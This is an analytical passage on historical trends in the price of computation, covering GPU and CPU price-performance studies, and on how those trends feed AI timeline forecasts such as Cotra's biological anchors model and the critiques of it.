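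AI Impacts found that peak performance per dollar was improving tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or every 12 years on tests by the benchmarking company Passmark. Both rates were slower than the long-run trend, but neither dataset showed any slowing between 2011 and 2017. AI Impacts acknowledged that the data could contain errors, and an error of one order of magnitude, which hardly matters over 75 years, can overwhelm a five-year trend. Because the group had searched for mistakes whenever a result looked unbelievable, it expected the remaining errors to favour believable results.

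Asya Bergal did another GPU study for the same group in 2019. Her results, as Epoch AI reports them, depended heavily on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers, every 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers, and every 1.8 years for 16-bit operations that combine a multiplication and an addition.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, thought the last of these estimates unreliable because it came from only nine data points. In 2022 it combined two existing datasets to cover 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Across these GPUs, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.24 to 2.72. For the 26 GPUs that researchers had used in notable machine-learning work, the doubling time was 2.07 years, but the interval was 1.54 to 3.13, so the difference could be due to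 chance. Laboratories could also have switched from middling chips to better ones, which would make the trend look faster even if the chips on sale improved no faster than before.

Epoch AI's results are closer to the 2017 findings when the comparison is limited to the cheapest computation available, which is what AI Impacts tracked. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years describes GPUs in general. When it looked only at the GPUs that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in each month, the doubling time rose to 2.95 years. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes 9.8 years, close to the fast end of the AI Impacts range.

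A single trend line may also hide a slowdown. Coyle and Hampton fitted a trend to the same 470 GPUs but let the slope change in 2015. The halving time rose from 2.1 years before 2015 to 3.7 years after.

The most recent of these studies, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026), finds faster progress. It covers chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025 by NVIDIA, which dominates the market for AI hardware. Performance per dollar grew 40.8% a year for 16-bit numbers and 31.3% for 32-bit numbers.

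| Study | Hardware and measure | Halving time (years) | Years for a tenfold fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, 32-bit peak | 3.0–4.8 | 10–16 |
| AI Impacts, 2017 | GPUs, Passmark | 3.7 | 12 |
| Epoch AI | All GPUs, 2006–21, 32-bit peak | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI | Best-value GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2.95 | 9.8 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2005–15, SPEC | 3.4 | 11 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs, 2015–22, SPEC | 21 | 71 |
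| Coyle and Hampton | GPUs, 2015–22, 32-bit peak | 3.7 | 12 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 16-bit peak | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 32-bit peak | 2.5 | 8.5 |

### Why the rates differ

Much of the speed of the 16-bit trend comes from specialised hardware. NVIDIA added hardware for 16-bit numbers in 2016, and in 2017 it introduced Tensor Cores, circuits for the matrix arithmetic that AI models use. Del Sozzo and colleagues count Tensor Core performance wherever it is available, and use the 32-bit speed for chips without 16-bit hardware. Their trend therefore includes the gain from switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. AI developers do benefit from that switch, but they cannot keep reducing the number of bits forever, because numbers with too few bits are not useful.

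The choice of chips also affects the estimated growth rate. Estimates of yearly growth in 16-bit performance are 26 to 37 percentage points lower in analyses that cover a wider range of hardware, including one by Epoch AI, than in the NVIDIA study. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the broader analyses give too much weight to chips that few people use for AI. This is a fair point about measuring what AI companies have been able to buy, but the narrower selection makes the NVIDIA study less informative about computing in general.

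Coyle and Hampton's combined price indexes for CPUs and GPUs show how much the mixture can matter. They had no data on how much people used each, so they tried different assumptions. At the 2015–22 rate, a tenfold fall in price would take about 54 years if GPUs made up 5% of the total by the end of the period, but 12 years if they made up half.

Most of the GPU studies use theoretical peak speeds, which manufacturers calculate from a chip's specifications and which exceed the speeds users get. AI Impacts assumed that the ratio between the two stays roughly constant, which would make the trend correct anyway. The NVIDIA data give some reason to doubt this. Memory bandwidth per dollar grew only 7.8% a year, or tenfold in about 31 years. Bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory, so a program that spends much of its time waiting for data will have gained far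 less than the peak figures suggest.

Sources also measure price differently. Del Sozzo and colleagues use launch prices without adjusting for inflation, so they slightly understate the fall in real terms. The Passmark figures use the prices on sale at each date, which can include discounts on old chips. Rental prices include the provider's margin and other costs, so they can rise or fall without any change in the chips. AI Impacts estimated that cloud computing cost around a hundred times as much as other forms in 2015. The hourly price of one cloud machine then fell from $1.17 to $0.62 in two and a half years, faster than the price of the underlying hardware.

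### Dearer chips and cheaper computation

Computation can become cheaper even when chip prices rise. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' data, launch prices rose 14.8% a year on average, and 22.7% a year for the top-performing GPUs. Performance grew faster than price in both groups, so the price per operation fell. At the average 16-bit rate of progress, the price of an unchanged chip would have to rise by about 41% to cancel one year's gain.

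Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and similar applications, together with supply disruptions after 2020, may help explain why the cost of single floating-point tasks on CPUs rose. They add that CPU prices had begun to fall more slowly before the pandemic, so shortages cannot be the whole explanation.

A smaller price rise would cancel a year's improvement in memory per dollar than in arithmetic per dollar. On NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, memory capacity per dollar improved only 9% a year, so a 9% price increase would cancel a year's gain. A memory shortage could therefore raise the cost of holding a large AI model on a chip while the cost per operation at peak performance continued to fall.

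Launch prices would be slow to show either effect because they record what a chip cost when it came out. If demand outstrips supply, buyers may pay more than the launch price, and rental rates may rise for chips already in use. A forecaster estimating what a particular computation will cost next year should therefore look at current purchase and rental prices, even if the launch-price trend is a better guide to the next decade.

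## Compute prices in the biological anchors report and other AI forecasts

Forecasters were comparing computers with the brain long before Nordhaus published his series. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg all started their forecasts from the number of operations a human brain performs per second.

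Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, looked at the cost of training an AI system instead of the speed needed to run one. Ajeya Cotra wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. She wanted to know when a developer could afford the computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world would be comparable to the industrial revolution. In her model,

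affordable training compute = FLOP per dollar × spending on the largest training run

She compares this with the computation that training would require, which falls over time as algorithms improve. She estimates the starting requirements, for 2020 algorithms, from six comparisons with biology. According to Epoch AI's summary, the median estimates range from about 10^28 FLOP, based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to age 32, to about 10^41 FLOP, based on the whole evolution of animals with neurons.

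By a rough calculation, falling prices account for about a third of the gain in effective training compute between 2025 and 2040 in Cotra's forecast, measured in orders of magnitude. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and about $100 billion in 2040, a factor of 100. Her price trend multiplies FLOP per dollar by 64 over those 15 years, so the 2040 budget would buy about 2.6 × 10^30 FLOP. Better algorithms add a further factor of 32 if they halve the compute required every three years. The share from prices grows later because Cotra limits spending to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

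### Cotra's price inputs

Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10^17 FLOP in 2025, that the price would then halve every 2.5 years, and that FLOP per dollar would level off at 10^24. If the price kept halving at that rate, FLOP per dollar would reach the ceiling in about 53 years.

Cotra based the starting level on the rental price of the V100, an NVIDIA data-centre GPU, at about $1 an hour. She assumed that a training run would use a third of the chip's peak speed, which is 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar in 2020. If the price per FLOP halved twice by 2025, a dollar would buy 6 × 10^17 FLOP, slightly more than her input.

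In 2022 Cotra raised the 2025 figure to 3.8 × 10^18. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists three reasons for the change. NVIDIA's newer A100 did two to three times as much computation per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price Cotra had used, and developers were now using about half of peak speed. Together, these changes justify multiplying the earlier figure by 6 to 13.5, and Cotra multiplied it by 9.5. At the rate of progress she assumed, an increase of that size would take about eight years.

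The halving time of 2.5 years was a compromise between two trends. Cotra estimated that computing per dollar doubled every one to two years until the mid-2000s and every three to four years between 2008 and 2018. She thought the recent trend was probably more informative and could well reflect diminishing returns in chipmaking. But the faster trend had lasted much longer and had continued through changes of hardware, so she was unwilling to assume that one slow decade would be followed by several more. The A100's improvement on the V100 also suggested a doubling time closer to two years.

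She also listed specific improvements that could make computation about 144 times cheaper over roughly 20 years. Lennart Heim summarises them in *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021).

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning | 6 |
| Chipmakers spread research costs over more years | 2 |
| Buyers keep each chip for longer | 2 |
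| Larger-scale production, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

The factor of six combines a threefold saving from moving data less and a twofold saving from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The last three gains depend on chip designs becoming more stable, so they would partly make up for a slowdown in the technology. All five together imply a halving time of 2.8 years, a little longer than the one she used.

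They would also leave FLOP per dollar nearly five orders of magnitude below Cotra's ceiling. For the rest of the increase, she relied on improvements nobody had yet identified and on new kinds of hardware, such as optical computing. She called her price estimates unusually unstable, said a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind, and trusted the forecast much less for years after about 2040.

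It is unconfirmed whether Cotra took her historical prices from Nordhaus or AI Impacts. Her report lists a notebook called "Compute price trends" but not the source of its data. Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* reproduces a chart, credited to Cotra and Wikimedia, that runs from mechanical devices through relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. This is probably a version of Kurzweil's chart. If so, Cotra and Nordhaus share a source, since Nordhaus used a list of Kurzweil's in 2001, but that doesn't mean she based her forecast on his series.

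### What Nordhaus's rates would have predicted

Computing prices fall much more slowly under Cotra's trend than at Nordhaus's postwar average rate, so computation would take much longer to become 1,000 times cheaper.

| Assumed trend | Halving time (years) | Years for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 1995–2006 (61% a year) | 1.1 | 11 |
| Nordhaus, since 1945 (45% a year) | 1.5 | 15 |
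| Cotra | 2.5 | 25 |
| Nordhaus, 1975–85 (22% a year) | 3.2 | 31 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 4.1 | 41 |

Nordhaus's series can also be extended from 2006, its last year, to 2025, when Cotra's forecast starts. His 2006 price is about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP per dollar when converted at his rough ratio. By 2025 this grows to 2 × 10^15 at 22% a year, 2 × 10^17 at 45% and 4 × 10^18 at 61%. The 45% result is about half of Cotra's original input, and the 61% result is almost exactly her 2022 revision.

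The second match is a coincidence. The three results differ by a factor of more than 1,600, so someone choosing the rate afterwards could match almost any figure. Prices also fell much more slowly than 61% a year. If the 2006 price had halved every 2.46 years, as Epoch AI found for GPUs in general, a dollar would buy about 7 × 10^15 FLOP in 2025, roughly 500 times less than Cotra's revised figure.

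Most of that gap probably comes from comparing different things. Nordhaus priced a whole personal computer that someone uses for 2,000 hours a year. Cotra's revised figure is for a data-centre chip that does low-precision arithmetic and costs a large buyer less than the usual rental price. Switching from one to the other produces a large one-off gain, and extrapolating at 61% a year happens to give a similar result.

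### Barnett's objections

Matthew Barnett thought Cotra's price forecast was too optimistic. In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), he expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or to fall more slowly as chips approached physical limits. Heat had already slowed progress in ordinary processors, and the growth of the fastest supercomputers had slowed too. He saw only a 20% chance of a lasting return to faster progress, and so about an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

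Commenters replied that the price of computing in general was the wrong measure. AI developers could benefit from specialised chips, lower-precision arithmetic and better networking even if ordinary processors improved slowly. One commenter expected this advantage to last perhaps ten years, since specialisation cannot speed up the trend forever. The price of 16-bit arithmetic on NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs has since halved about every two years, which supports this reply for the chips that AI companies buy. These data do not show what happens after the gains from specialisation run out, and most of Cotra's forecast covers that later period.

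A commenter from the semiconductor industry raised a problem with the long-term price projection. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, opened a $17 billion plant in 2020, when world GDP was about $85 trillion. If both trends continued, by about 2080 one factory would cost as much as the whole world produces in a year. Another commenter answered that each new factory also produces more, which has kept the cost per chip fairly steady. But that holds only while someone can afford to build the factory, and smaller ones are less efficient. Rising factory costs are a good reason to doubt that compute prices will have a constant halving time over 50 years, though they have little bearing on the next ten.

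Barnett's main complaint was that Cotra used a probability distribution for the amount of computation required, but single numbers for price, spending and algorithmic progress. Her final probabilities therefore didn't reflect any doubt about, for example, whether prices would halve every two years or every four. He concluded that her report should barely narrow anyone's view of when transformative AI would arrive. Barnett was right about the method but, as a commenter pointed out, adding uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as later ones.

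### The superforecasters' estimate

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts. Some of its questions resembled the inputs to Cotra's model, and Hadshar put the answers into the model.

| Input or result | Cotra | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
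| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10^18 in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10^17 in 2024 |
| Halving time of price | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Halving time of the computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Chance that the compute is affordable by 2050 | about 46% | about 20% |

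With the superforecasters' inputs, the model's median date for transformative AI moves from Cotra's 2050 to about 2090. The biggest cause is slower growth in spending, followed by a slower fall in prices.

The halving time of 4.1 years is weak evidence against Cotra's. Hadshar inferred it from tournament predictions for 2024 and 2050, which only 31 or 32 superforecasters made. The question was about the lowest retail price of a widely used processor, so it left out bulk discounts and some of the gains specific to machine learning. In one team, five of the eight forecasters used faulty data. Many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted prices worse than those already available.

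By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the FLOP a dollar could buy was above both Cotra's figure and the superforecasters' 90% interval for 2024. The superforecasters' error in the starting level doesn't prove that their long-run rate was wrong, but it affects that rate. A higher figure for 2024, with the same forecast for 2050, would have implied an even longer halving time.

The 2090 date wasn't the superforecasters' own view either. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as world output growing by more than 15% in a year. Cotra's model gives about 35% with their inputs, so their doubts went well beyond the price of computing.

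### Does the forecast just assume Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restates an assumption that Moore's law will continue. If computation keeps getting cheaper for long enough, a developer will eventually be able to afford almost any required amount, including enough to rerun evolution.

Scott Alexander disagrees in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He says that continued progress is one of many background assumptions, like no meteor hitting the Earth, and that the model is still useful for calculating a date. He also thinks AGI is on track to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the objection hardly matters.

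The meteor comparison is too generous to Cotra. A large meteor impact is very unlikely in any given decade, whereas computing progress has slowed before, including in the years just before she wrote. Her model is also sensitive to where progress stops. If prices never improve beyond the 144-fold gain she could list, it gives a 34% chance of transformative AI by 2100. A further sixfold improvement raises this to 52%, and the maximum improvement she assumes raises it to 78%. More than half of that 78% therefore depends on improvements beyond those she listed.

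Alexander's second answer is stronger, at least for early dates. In the calculation for 2040, higher spending and better algorithms together contribute more than lower prices do, and computation only has to become 64 times cheaper. Nostalgebraist's objection applies mainly to the high probabilities late in the century.

### Other forecasts that use compute prices

Some forecasters needed a price trend only to work out how fast spending would have to rise. In 2018 Ryan Carey estimated how long developers could sustain the roughly tenfold annual growth in computation that OpenAI had reported for the largest training runs. He took his price trends from AI Impacts, whose work included a comparison of Nordhaus's series with others, so his link to Nordhaus is indirect. If computation gets ten times cheaper every four years, spending has to rise tenfold about every 1.3 years to sustain that growth,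 and if the same price drop takes 12 years, every 1.1 years. The price trend made little difference because computation was growing much faster than prices were falling. *Transformative AI and Compute* reports Carey's finding that the growth could last between 3.5 and 10 years if spending were limited to 1% of US GDP.

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders included the cost of running AI in the forecast in their 2023 paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% Likely*. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each assuming the earlier ones hold, and got 0.4%. They gave a 16% probability to the condition that AI can do a person's work for less than $25 an hour. If that condition were certain, the other nine would still give only 2.5%, so their conclusion doesn't depend on price alone. No link between this paper and Nordhaus's work has been confirmed.

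Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines investment, hardware price-performance and algorithmic progress, as Cotra did. It replaces her biological comparisons with a compute requirement based on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors shrink as developers train it with more compute.

The compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario about the rapid development of AI, starts from chip production. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow about 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027, with a factor of 1.65 from making more chips and 1.35 from making better ones. Over such a short period, factory capacity may limit developers more than the price of each operation does, and a price series like Nordhaus's does not measure that capacity.

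### How Cotra's inputs compare with later data

Alexander judges that Cotra was close on price but badly wrong on algorithms. His figures come from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), which updates a successor to Cotra's model. Tom Davidson built that successor in 2023, adding the effect of AI on AI research. Crox used Epoch AI's estimates of recent trends, so the two assessments aren't independent.

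According to those estimates, hardware becomes 35% to 60% more cost-effective each year. Cotra's halving time implies 32%, so she was slightly too cautious about the rate. Her original starting level was much less accurate, since she later raised it almost tenfold.

Algorithms improved about threefold a year, compared with the 1.3-fold Cotra assumed. Over five years the difference compounds to a 65-fold error, while the error in the rate of price decline compounds to less than threefold. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for a system nobody has built. Alexander argues that image classification was a relatively easy task with less room left to improve than frontier AI. Cotra had said she spent less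 time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

Alexander writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year and that it actually improved 10.7-fold. The first number is probably a slip, because he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation. According to Crox, Davidson's model projected growth of about 2.5-fold a year, and the actual growth was about 12-fold.

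Faster growth explains only part of the change in the forecast date. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's model, the date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. He brought it to around 2030 by also cutting the computation required from 10^36 to about 10^32 FLOP, in a unit that counts better algorithms as extra computation. He based that cut on his estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, which he admits is hard to support with data.
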